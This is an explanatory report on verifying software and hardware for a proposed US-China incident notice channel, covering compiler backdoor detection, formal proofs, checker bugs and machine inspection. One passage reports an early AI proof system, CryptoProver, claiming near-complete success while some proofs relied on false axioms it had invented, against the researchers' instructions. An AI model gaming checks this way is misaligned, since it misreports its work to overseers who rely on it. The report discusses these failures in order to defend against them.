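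As with any reproducible build, the governments still need to read the source code after a match. Wheeler warns of "pop-up" attacks, in which an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to one version of the source code and removes it from the next. Reviewers who skip that version will find nothing, although its binary may already have infected later versions. The governments should therefore repeat the test if they change compilers.

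Two compilers might share a mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Wheeler accepts that the test could miss a shared mistake, but argues this matters little for finding sabotage, because two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. The two compilers also have to agree only when compiling the compiler.

### Three trials and several false alarms

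Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the independent compiler. The results differed, and he traced the differences to two harmless causes. A bug made tcc choose a six-byte form of some instructions where a three-byte form would have done the same thing. Tcc also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but used only 10, so the other two held whatever was already in memory. After he changed tcc's source code to avoid both problems, the files matched exactly.

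Wheeler next tested his method on a compiler that had actually been subverted. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one that secretly altered a login program. Each could compile the clean source code into a copy of itself. Wheeler's method produced a match for the clean compiler and a mismatch for the other, and he used the differences between the files to find the code that detected the login program.

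Wheeler used GCC to find out whether the method would work on a large compiler. He and a colleague could not recreate the copy supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, because the distributor had not recorded enough about how it was built. He therefore made a fresh binary of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with an Intel compiler, which had failed to compile three newer versions.

The GCC trial also began with a mismatch, even though Wheeler had made both builds use the same folder name. After a long search, he found that GCC's build scripts had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, contrary to the documentation. Once he corrected this, every file matched.

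This is good evidence that the method can handle a full-sized compiler. But Wheeler left the assembler, linker and operating system out of the GCC test, and any of them could have contained a backdoor. The assembler turns a compiler's output into machine instructions, and the linker joins the pieces into a finished program. Two governments would need to test both as parts of the compiler.

All the false alarms came from ordinary software faults or missing information. Officials should therefore expect mismatches and give engineers time to explain them before anyone accuses the other side of sabotage.

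### Each government brings its own compiler

Wheeler's method suits rival governments well because each can choose its own independent compiler. Washington and Beijing could each run the test without trusting, or even seeing, the compiler the other chose. Wheeler points out that a defender can also keep the independent compiler secret, which makes it very hard for an attacker to subvert it in advance.

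Each side sends a commitment to the hash of its result before either reveals it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both results match the suspect compiler | The compiler corresponds to its source code, unless TW and TB both contain the same alteration as it does |
| The results match each other but not the suspect compiler | Somebody has altered the suspect compiler, or its supplier gave the wrong source code or settings |
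| Only one result matches the suspect compiler | One test went wrong, or one independent compiler has the same alteration as the suspect compiler |
| All three files differ | The teams have probably missed a build setting, or the parent is not deterministic |

If the two results match each other but not the suspect compiler, the governments can discard the suspect binary and use the one they both built. Washington and Beijing each have reason to accept it because each built it starting from its own compiler. To put the same backdoor in both results, someone would have to subvert two compilers that rival governments had chosen separately.

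As with reports of flaws in the source code, the rules could require any government that reports a mismatch to submit evidence, in this case its final file, B2. The file should not reveal how the secret compiler works, because a B2 produced honestly depends only on the published source code and settings.

The governments could skip diverse double-compiling and each compile the incident program with its own compiler. Neither would depend on a shared compiler, but their binaries would differ, so they could no longer detect sabotage in either build room by comparing hashes. Each government would also have to rely completely on a single compiler. With diverse double-compiling, an attacker has to subvert both the shared compiler and the one used to check it.

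### Compilers with the same ancestors

Compilers from rival countries can be less independent than they look. Most C and C++ programmers now use GCC, Microsoft's compiler, or one based on LLVM, an open-source set of compiler components. Huawei's BiSheng compiler uses LLVM, and so does Intel's current compiler, which replaced the one used in Wheeler's GCC test. If the United States chose Intel's current compiler and China chose Huawei's, the two compilers would share a great deal of code.

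A compiler can inherit a backdoor from another compiler even if the two share no source code. LLVM's developers originally built it with GCC, so a subverted GCC could in principle have put a backdoor into LLVM's first binaries, and later versions could have passed it on. Wheeler therefore recommends checking a suspect compiler with one that shares none of its source code and was never compiled by any version of it. He considers such inheritance difficult, because the attacker would need to recognise a compiler that might not have existed when the attack began. But an intelligence agency that kept its access to GCC could have added a new trigger once LLVM appeared.

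An old compiler offers some protection, because one from the 1990s is unlikely to contain a trigger for a compiler written twenty years later. This holds only if the copy is really that old. Wheeler advises using protected original media and comparing copies that different people have kept.

A government could also write a new compiler. It can be slow and limited, because it has to compile only one program, the parent. Programmers have written compilers for most of C in about ten thousand lines. The government would need an existing compiler to build the new one, but a backdoor in the existing compiler is unlikely to recognise an unpublished program.

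Recent versions of GCC would be a poor choice of shared compiler. GCC's source code has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and C++ is so complicated that few organisations could write a compiler for it from scratch. A small C compiler written in plain C, such as tcc, would be much easier to check.

Shared operating systems and hardware weaken the test in a similar way. If both teams use Linux on Intel processors, the same hidden flaw could alter both results. An operating system could also show auditors a clean compiler while running a different one. Wheeler proposes countering this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk without using the suspect operating system.

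The teams can also use different processors. Washington could run its test on an Intel machine and Beijing on one with a Loongson processor, a Chinese design with its own instruction set. The two B1 binaries would contain instructions for different processors, but if the compiler's source code is portable, both can still produce the same B2. A flaw in one processor would then be unlikely to affect both results. But a match does not test the processor that finally runs the incident program.

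### Building everything from 357 bytes

Engineers can also avoid large ready-made compilers by using a *bootstrappable build*. They start with a seed, a binary small enough for a person to read, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. They repeat this until they have a modern compiler.

In April 2023, the developers of Guix announced that they could build their software collection in this way, starting from a program of 357 bytes called hex0. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores the comments, and writes each pair as one byte. At a minute per byte, an expert could check it in about six hours. The main stages that follow are:

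1. Hex1 and hex2 add labels, so that programmers no longer have to calculate every memory address by hand.
2. M0, a simple assembler, lets them write short names instead of numbers for instructions.
3. A small compiler, written for that assembler, translates a limited form of C.
4. M2-Planet, a compiler written in limited C, handles more of the language.
5. GNU Mes, which includes a C compiler, builds a modified version of tcc.
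6. Tcc builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones in turn.

The first four stages come from a project called stage0. The complete route to a modern GCC has many more steps, because each compiler also needs libraries and other tools. A related project, live-bootstrap, builds more than a hundred packages along the way.

Guix once started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries. Its developers used GNU Mes to help cut this to roughly 60 megabytes by 2020, before they reached hex0. By 2023 the method covered most of a collection of more than 22,000 packages. Some languages remain difficult because their compilers, such as the main one for Haskell, have long depended on earlier binaries of themselves.

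The 357-byte figure leaves out some of what the build relies on. Guix ran the build steps with a ready-made copy of another program, Guile, which was several megabytes long. The build also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Wheeler describes a project called builder-hex0 that addresses this by building a small kernel from hex0 and using it to build a C compiler. Auditors still have to trust the processor and the software built into the machine.

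Developers have also used the two methods together. Wheeler reports that they built GNU Mes on Guix, Debian and NixOS using three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got an identical binary every time. He believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling apart from his own. He cautions that the test increased confidence only somewhat, because the three systems shared the Linux kernel and other components, and all used GCC.

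### Labour and remaining trust

The two methods require different kinds of work:

| | Diverse double-compiling | Building from a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Code to write | An independent compiler for each government, unless it already has a suitable one | Little, because public projects already supply the steps |
| Code to read | The suspect compiler and its parent | The seed and every program between it and the final compiler |
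| Likely delays | Explaining mismatches | Getting very old software to build on current machines |
| Still trusted | The independent compiler does not share the suspect compiler's backdoor | Reviewers have not missed a backdoor at any stage |
| Also trusted | The operating system and hardware | The operating system and hardware, plus any ready-made program that runs the steps |

Reading the code is likely to take the most time. If a reviewer can read 200 lines an hour, a compiler with five million lines, a reasonable order of magnitude for GCC, would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of forty-hour weeks. If the programs from hex0 to tcc came to 100,000 lines, the same reviewer could read them in 500 hours, or about 12 weeks.

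The governments should therefore stop at tcc if they can write the incident program in plain C. Each could build tcc from the seed on its own type of machine, then check the result with its own independent compiler. Tcc produces slower programs than GCC, but speed hardly matters for a four-byte notice.

Honest mistakes are a bigger concern. Far more people use GCC than tcc, so they have had more chances to find its bugs. The fault that lengthened tcc's instructions in Wheeler's trial could also make tcc produce incorrect code for other programs. Diverse double-compiling might not reveal such a fault, because it checks whether a compiler matches its source code, not whether the source code is correct. The governments would still need to test the finished program thoroughly or use a compiler that has been mathematically proven correct.

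## Proving by machine that the code meets its specification

Reviewers and testers can find flaws in a program, but they can seldom show that none remain. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input, so it can rule out whole classes of flaw.

Every step of such a proof must follow by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from a short list of axioms. A program called a proof checker tests the steps one at a time. This checking needs no insight, even though finding a proof can take experts years. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, one independent checker took about 37 minutes to recheck mathlib, a very large library of mathematics written for the proof system Lean.

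Machine-checked proofs suit rival governments because one side can check the other's proof without trusting its engineers or following their reasoning. American engineers could spend a year on a proof, and Chinese auditors could check it overnight on their own machine, with a checker that their own programmers wrote. The auditors would still have to read the specification and the axioms, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would not show that the code does what it should.

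### Four properties of the notice

A specification for the four-field notice can treat its 32 bits as one whole number, n. A drill is n = 0. For a real notice:

n = 2^31 + category × 2^28 + minute × 2^8 + help × 2^7

Here category is a number from 0 to 4, minute is a number from 0 to 525,599 counted from the start of the year, and help is 0 or 1. The receiving program must accept these values of n and reject all others. The seven spare bits need no separate rule because the formula cannot set them. The specification allows 5 × 525,600 × 2 = 5,256,000 real notices and one drill, out of about 4.3 billion possible values.

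Engineers prove *functional correctness* by showing that the program's answer agrees with the specification for every input. The proof would fail on the faulty line `last & 127 != 0`, and many tools would produce a counterexample, such as a notice whose last byte is 2. In this case a computer could also try all 4.3 billion values in a few minutes.

Nobody can test the authentication tag that way, because its key alone has 2^256 possible values. Poly1305 calculates with 130-bit numbers, which the program has to store in pieces, and a mistake in carrying from one piece to the next may affect only one input in billions. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, give a typical statement about this kind of arithmetic. In plain notation it reads:

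value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod p

The function "value" turns the stored pieces into the number they represent, and p is a fixed prime. The proof has to cover every a and b.

*Memory safety* means the program uses only the memory set aside for the data it is handling. Every message should be 20 bytes long. If an intruder sends 12 bytes and the program reads 20 anyway, the last eight come from whatever lies next in memory, perhaps part of an unused pad. Engineers can prevent this by proving that 0 ≤ i < L whenever the program reads position i of a message of length L, counting from zero. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a language designed for such proofs. It points out that the proofs rule out memory errors whoever wrote the code, so the argument would work equally well for a rival's engineers.

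Timing can reveal a secret even when the program's output is correct. Suppose the program compares a received tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure the delay and keep trying against the same key will find the first byte in at most 256 attempts, then the second, and so on. Finding the whole 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, whereas blind guessing could take 2^128. The proof must show that any two runs with the same public data but different secrets execute the same instructions in the same order and use the same memory addresses.

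*Protocol security* concerns the design, so engineers can study it before anyone has written code. For the notice, a useful claim is that an intruder who sees a valid message and gets one attempt to replace it with a forgery succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2^103. This bound follows from the published analysis of Poly1305 for messages of up to 16 bytes, if the one-time key is random and secret. Cryptographers can check such arguments with EasyCrypt, a proof system designed for them. A proof about the design does not show whether a program leaks the key through its timing.

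### What the seL4 team proved

The notice program also relies on the operating system, which can read its pads and change its messages. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4, first developed in Sydney, is a microkernel, a small core that controls access to memory and hardware and leaves everything else to separate programs.

In 2009, the developers of the seL4 kernel completed a proof that its C code meets its specification. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, explains in *seL4* that this rules out crashes, reads beyond the end of an array and other common faults in the kernel. The team also proved that the specification has certain security properties, including that a program running on seL4 can read or change only what it has permission to read or change.

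Two governments could use this to keep the pads in one compartment and the network software in another, so an intruder who took over the network software still could not read the pads.

In its proofs, the team assumed that the boot code and several hundred lines of assembly language are correct, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. The proofs cover only one processor core at a time, although work on several cores is under way. They don't rule out timing leaks, because the official description of a processor leaves out how long each instruction takes.

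seL4 also does very little by itself. It has no file system, network functions or device drivers, so developers have to add them, and Heiser admits that this has taken rare expertise. He and his colleagues have built an operating system, LionsOS, from small components that run on seL4. Its driver for one network chip has 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux driver. But nobody has yet proved LionsOS correct as a whole.

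### Twelve person-years for 8,500 lines

The proof of functional correctness covered about 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof, more than 23 for every line of code. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, put the effort at about 12 person-years and the cost at about $350 per line of code. For 8,500 lines, that is about $3 million.

Other accounts give different totals. Heiser's article counts 11 person-years, excluding tools that other projects could reuse. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20 for the original proof effort. The original project report from 2009 explains most of the gap, since it attributes 11 person-years to proofs specific to seL4 and nine to general tools and libraries. The lower figure is more relevant to a later project that can use those tools.

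The cost per line is a poor guide to programs of other sizes, because effort grew with the square of the size of the specification. Doubling the specification would mean about four times the work. Heiser shows what this means for a program split into separate parts. If one specification of size n takes effort n², then k equal parts take:

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Four parts would therefore need a quarter of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the parts' specifications together would almost certainly be larger than the original. The relationship still gives the governments a strong reason to leave optional features out of the specification.

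### Proofs about the binary

A proof about C code is no help if the compiler mistranslates that code or adds a backdoor. The seL4 team dealt with this through *translation validation*. It compiles the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler, then uses separate tools to turn the binary and the C code into mathematical descriptions and prove that the two behave identically.

If GCC had added a backdoor to the kernel, this proof would fail. The governments would therefore not need to trust GCC or test it by diverse double-compiling, but they would have to trust the tools that compare the descriptions. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists such proofs for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. For the x86-64 processors in most servers, the team has proved only that the C code is correct.

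Translation validation must be repeated for each new binary. Engineers can instead prove once that a compiler always translates correctly, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria did for CompCert, a C compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found wrong translations in all the others. In CompCert, after about six processor-years of testing, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

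CompCert's developers built it with an ordinary compiler, so somebody could still have subverted its binary in the way Thompson described. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, avoids this problem. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, and this extended the proof to the compiler's binary.

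| | Translation validation | CompCert | CakeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | C | C | A dialect of ML |
| What the proof covers | One particular binary | Every translation from C to assembly | Every translation from source to machine code |
| Does it cover the compiler's own binary? | No, but it doesn't need to | No | Yes |
| Still trusted | The validation tools | The assembler, the linker and the compiler that built CompCert | The proof assistant and a small amount of code that connects programs to the operating system |

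All three also depend on an accurate description of the processor. For the incident program, CompCert best fits existing cryptographic code, which is mostly in C. CakeML's proof covers more, but its programs manage memory automatically, which makes their timing harder to control.

An ordinary compiler can also turn constant-time code into code whose timing depends on a secret. In 2020, Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a modified version of the CompCert compiler with a proof that it preserves constant timing.

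### Verified cryptography in use

The governments could start from an existing proof that Poly1305 is correct. The algorithm is part of HACL*, a library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University wrote and proved correct in F*, a language for programs and proofs. F* tools translate the proven code into C, and Firefox and Linux use the translated code. Python has also adopted code from HACL* for its standard hash functions.

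Bhargavan (2026), one of the developers of HACL*, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that 245,000 lines of F* yield 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The proofs cover memory safety and functional correctness. Users still have to trust F*, the tool that translates it to C, the C compiler and 1,800 lines of unproven connecting code. A related library, EverCrypt, combines HACL* with verified assembly code and chooses the fastest version that the processor supports.

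Newer work is mostly in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, develops libcrux, which includes the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The developers of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used by the messaging service Signal, have proved it correct. The blog Clawdbytes (2026) reports that Microsoft is using Lean to verify its SymCrypt library.

The Chinese government might hesitate to use a library that Microsoft researchers helped to write. But it could rerun the proofs and compile the code with its own copy of CompCert, and would then rely much less on Microsoft's good faith than if it had only reviewed the code.

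### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of the security company Symbolic Software began publishing flaws in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program would reuse message numbers and an attacker could forge messages. At one notice an hour, the counter would take about 490,000 years to return to zero, but an eight-bit counter would do so within days and a 16-bit counter within years.

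Bhargavan replied that this was the usual pattern. In his experience, bugs appear in unproven wrappers and platform-specific code, not in large verified components. He said that libcrux was young and that no bugs had been found in its verified code.

Kobeissi responded the same day in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). One of his examples concerns a step in ML-KEM that expands a d-bit number y by rounding 3,329 × y / 2^d to the nearest whole number. A programmer can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for a different step that divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the two versions give:

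- correct rule: (0 + 1) / 2, rounded down, is 0
- Cryspen's specification: (0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832

The program used the correct rule, so a complete proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept that part without a proof, although the documentation listed it as fully verified. Kobeissi also found a statement that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit. The checker had accepted it because the settings skipped slow proofs by default.

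Neither mistake in the ML-KEM specification made the program give wrong answers, so they contradict only the documentation, not Bhargavan's claim about running code. For two governments, an error in the documentation would be just as serious, because they would be relying on the proof to justify less testing and review.

Kobeissi sells security audits, so he has an interest in finding such problems, but anyone can check his arithmetic. He says that Cryspen closed his proposed fixes and later adopted them. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan's later admission that "we did not do great with these advisories".

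HACL* had similar trouble with specifications. Bhargavan reports that twice in nine years its developers found they had proved the code against a faulty specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. This is a good record for a library of its size, but it shows that experts can overlook an error in a specification for some time.

The two governments can avoid Cryspen's mistake if each reruns every proof from the beginning and rejects the program if the checker skips anything. They should also test the finished binary, including its wrappers, against known correct answers from an independent source.

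### When a false proof passes

Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted it. The July release notes from Lean (2026) explain that a malicious program could make Lean's own checker accept any theorem, and that the same proof could exploit an unrelated bug in older versions of nanoda.

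More bugs followed in August, some of which OpenAI researchers had found with the company's AI models. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe one false proof that nanoda also accepted, though Lean's developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found bugs of this kind in Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, and in many other systems.

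Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a way to "prove" false statements in Lean without a bug in the checker. When asked for one character from a very distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical rules gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A command that lists a proof's axioms exposed the trick, because the proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiled code was right.

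These attacks would worry rival governments, since either might write a proof to deceive the other. But whoever writes a false proof has to know which checkers it must fool. Each government could therefore keep its checker secret until the other had committed to the proof, as it would with its independent compiler. The governments could also agree to use only the simplest parts of the proof language and a fixed list of axioms.

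The governments could go further and prove the same result in two different proof systems, because a false proof that exploits a flaw in one is unlikely to work after translation into the other. For example, when a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was announced on 20 July 2026, people checked it in Lean that day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it separately in Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

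Some tools depend on much larger checkers. F* and Verus, a system for proving Rust programs correct, send many of their questions to Z3, a complicated program that searches for answers automatically. Users normally accept Z3's answer without a proof that a small checker could test, so a bug in Z3 could lead them to accept a false claim. The notice program is small enough that the governments could manage the extra work of using a proof assistant with a small checker.

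A tool may also prove something about the wrong program. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust into F*, then proves properties of the F* code. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that the translation can change details that matter for security. A proof about the finished binary would avoid this problem, because it would describe the instructions the processor runs.

### AI systems that write proofs

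AI systems have greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and a Chinese national laboratory reported that a model small enough to run on a local machine had proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems from the project behind seL4, an Australian kernel. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems. An American official would not need to trust the Chinese model, because the proof checker Isabelle checked every proof and would reject an invalid one from any source.

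The same month, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had proved part of a compiler correct. The researchers guided it and reviewed the result but wrote none of the formal proof.

Sun and colleagues then applied an AI system, CryptoProver, to a whole cryptographic library, curve25519-dalek. The library's original developers had reported that three people took five months to verify it. CryptoProver wrote a new set of proofs and internal specifications in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because people had already supplied the library's main specifications and a collection of trusted facts.

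An early version of CryptoProver shows why the governments must examine the axioms. It reported success on 97.1% of the library. When the researchers audited it, they found that 11 of its "proofs" depended on axioms it had invented, and that ten of the 11 were false. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The researchers had told the system not to do either, but nothing enforced the instructions.

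An automatic check enforced only the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held throughout. The researchers then added checks for invented axioms and for damage to other parts of the library. The same model started again and proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. The governments can use the same kind of checks on proofs by people, who also sometimes take shortcuts.

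A proof that passes such checks still covers only what it states. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, used Claude to write lean-zip, a compression program, over about 660 sessions. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the program's main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a certain size returns the original exactly. Somebody then tested the program on 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find a way to crash an unverified part of lean-zip and a bug in the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* identifies that bug as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

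People still write most specifications. *ShannonProver* (2026) used AI agents to write EasyCrypt proofs about cryptographic designs but left the specifications to experts. An AI system can draft a specification, but it may write one that is too easy to satisfy. If the only requirement is that the program never accepts a notice with a spare bit set, a program that rejects every notice meets it, and a checker would accept the proof. The specification has to state which notices the program must accept as well as which it must reject.

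A specification can also be short and precise but wrong. The one at the start of this section allows 525,600 minutes in a year, but a leap year has 527,040. A program correctly proved to meet that specification would reject every real notice sent on 31 December 2028. An AI system might well point out the missing day, but officials from both governments would still have to agree on what the time field means, and someone on each side should check the specification against a calendar.

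## Whose machine runs the code

Even a proof about the finished binary assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes. Whoever controls the machine can make that assumption false by swapping the processor. They can also attach a second processor that reads the memory, or load a different program after the auditors leave.

Suppose Beijing wants to confirm that a machine in Washington is running the agreed binary, so it asks the machine for the program's hash. An altered machine could keep a clean copy of the binary on its disk, calculate the hash from that copy, and run something else, and Beijing would still receive the right 64 characters. Beijing could rule out a stored answer by sending a fresh random number and asking for a hash of the number and the program together, but the altered machine could calculate that from the clean copy too.

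Inspecting a machine is harder than checking a file. The hardware designer Andrew Huang explains on his blog bunniestudios that a computer can check a program's hash immediately before running it, which leaves an intruder little time to change anything. But no "hardware hash function" ties a finished device to its design files, and many people handle the device between the factory and the user.

### Two machines, two owners

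Whether the governments write separate implementations or share code, neither has to trust the other's hardware if the protocol is sound. But each still has to trust its own hardware, which may contain a processor made in a foreign factory.

If Washington chooses an Intel processor and Beijing chooses a Loongson, the same binary cannot run on both. The governments can still compare hashes if each builds both binaries, but they must then test and approve two binaries for every version. They could avoid the extra work by agreeing on one instruction set, the list of instructions that a processor can execute. RISC-V is a natural candidate because anyone may design a chip for it without paying for a licence, and companies in both countries already design such chips.

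### CATALINK's build-it-yourself hotline

CATALINK is a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. According to *About CATALINK*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, would publish an open-source design, and each state would build its own devices with parts bought from suppliers it trusts.

An official would type a message on a small device called the Puck, which would encrypt it before sending it. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route, and an always-on network called ROCCS, owned jointly by the states, would carry the message. Because of the encryption, someone who sabotaged ROCCS could block or delay messages but not read them.

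The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a report on the workshop that developed the concept, specifies a RISC-V processor for the Puck. Each state could design its own or choose an existing open design, then have the chip made at the factory it trusted most. All machine code in the start-up software would have published source, and each stage would check the next before running it. The operating system would be built around the seL4 kernel.

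Each government would choose a cipher it trusts to encrypt the messages it sends. The United States could use AES, for example, and China a Chinese cipher. The receiver's device would have to run the sender's cipher too, so auditors in both countries would have to check both ciphers. The choice also matters to the receiver because a third party who broke the sender's cipher might be able to forge messages.

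Representatives would exchange keys in person before any two leaders could communicate, much as Washington and Moscow delivered their one-time tapes through embassies. Both ends would hold the same secret keys, so the system would not need the public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break.

Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach in 2019 and described the encryption in the paper *Hotline Cryptography*. The summary of Grosse (2020) in *Security Through Simplicity Podcast* says he aimed for a system "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors". In a passage from the paper quoted by the Nautilus Institute, he notes that officials who need to talk securely to partners they don't fully trust sometimes use obsolete encryption devices, because losing one to an enemy would not be a catastrophe. A cheap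 device with a public design could do the same job.

The Institute for Security and Technology also plans to use formal methods to limit design errors, and to invite red teams (friendly attackers) from around the world to try to break in before anyone relies on the system.

The Puck is simple compared with a telephone, but complex for the job of handling a four-byte notice. Its planned gigabyte of memory could hold 250 million such notices. It would also have USB and HDMI connections for a keyboard and screen, and the parts that handle these connections often contain their own software. The workshop report suggests a 32-bit processor to save space and power, but the seL4 team's proofs about RISC-V binaries cover the 64-bit version. An incident device could do without some of these features, and its designers should choose a processor that the proofs cover.

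The Puck would be fast enough for some incidents. The workshop report estimates that it would take about ten minutes at best to start the Puck, write and send a message, and decrypt and read it at the other end, including a first translation. The report suggests saving time with messages that both sides have translated in advance. The four-field notice already works this way, since a category number needs no translation.

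### A few messages and no adopters

Grosse has published his code in a public repository, *hotline*, under the name n2vi. It is a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages. He says it is still far from ready for real use and hopes an international team will build the professional version. His message-handling code is written in Go, a programming language that adds a lot of supporting code to every binary, so auditors would have to check that code too.

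The Swiss and German foreign ministries support CATALINK politically and financially, but no government is known to have adopted it. *The CATALINK Brief*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, still discusses what will happen "if states choose to adopt" the system. The institute's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (July 2026) describes CATALINK as a blueprint and acknowledges that the political moment for such a channel "may feel far off". The institute's newest report on the subject, Murphy's *Lost Signals* (2026), offers political and technical recommendations for nuclear hotlines.

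In *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, Wehsener and Mishra (2023) summarise a London workshop where participants from countries including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan discussed the CATALINK design. They conclude that it provides "a basis for conversation", which falls well short of a Chinese or American endorsement.

Each government should keep a tested spare incident device, because a broken one could make it hard to tell technical failure from deliberate deception. Participants in a Geneva workshop in February 2026 had increasing trouble telling the two apart as they played four fictional nuclear powers whose communications were failing (Institute for Security and Technology, *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, 2026).

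The 2020 workshop report estimated that a Puck prototype would take a year and cost $10 million to $12 million. It budgeted another $18 million to $22 million over two years for ROCCS, which has to survive a nuclear war. An AI incident channel could avoid most of the ROCCS cost by using existing communication lines.

Grosse wants to reserve CATALINK for heads of government and their official successors, so civilian agencies exchanging AI incident notices would need their own system. His licence allows anyone to reuse CATALINK's code and designs.

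### Ten machines, five opened

Building one's own device is no help if both governments have to put their secrets into the same machine, for example to compare confidential incident lists. Neither would accept a machine that the other had built. They can instead buy several identical machines together and take some of them apart:

1. Officials from both countries choose an ordinary commercial model and buy ten from a seller's stock, without telling the seller what they are for.
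2. Both governments seal all ten and store them under joint guard.
3. They pick five at random, using numbers that each side committed to in advance, so that neither can steer the choice.
4. Experts from both countries take those five apart. None of the five ever goes into service, because somebody could have altered it during the inspection.
5. If the experts find nothing, the governments pick one of the other five at random as the working machine.

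Suppose that somebody has altered three of the ten. There are C(10,5) = 252 ways to choose five machines from ten, and C(7,5) = 21 of them include only unaltered machines. The chance of opening at least one altered machine is therefore:

1 − 21/252 = 92%

A saboteur who alters fewer machines is harder to catch but less likely to have one in service:

| Altered machines out of ten | Opening five finds at least one | Inspectors find nothing and an altered machine goes into service |
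|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With ten machines, a saboteur's best strategy is to alter just one. That machine has a one in ten chance of being chosen to run the code, no matter how many of the others the inspectors open. The governments can reduce that chance only by buying more machines. With a hundred, it falls to 1%. They would still have to open a substantial share of them, because otherwise the saboteur could alter them all with little risk of being caught.

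*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), an arms-control proposal, suggests that inspectors bring n copies of their equipment and let the host country take apart n − 2. The inspectors then use the remaining two interchangeably. If they bring ten copies and alter two, there is only a 1 in 45 chance that the host takes apart neither altered copy. But if they alter just one, it has a 20% chance of being among the last two.

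All these figures depend on experts recognising an altered machine whenever they open one. If they recognise it only half the time, the 92% chance of catching a saboteur who altered three machines falls to 59%.

### Seals and joint custody

Random selection shows only what the machines were like on the day of the inspection. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, the two countries regularly had to rely on each other's equipment long after examining it. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between visits.

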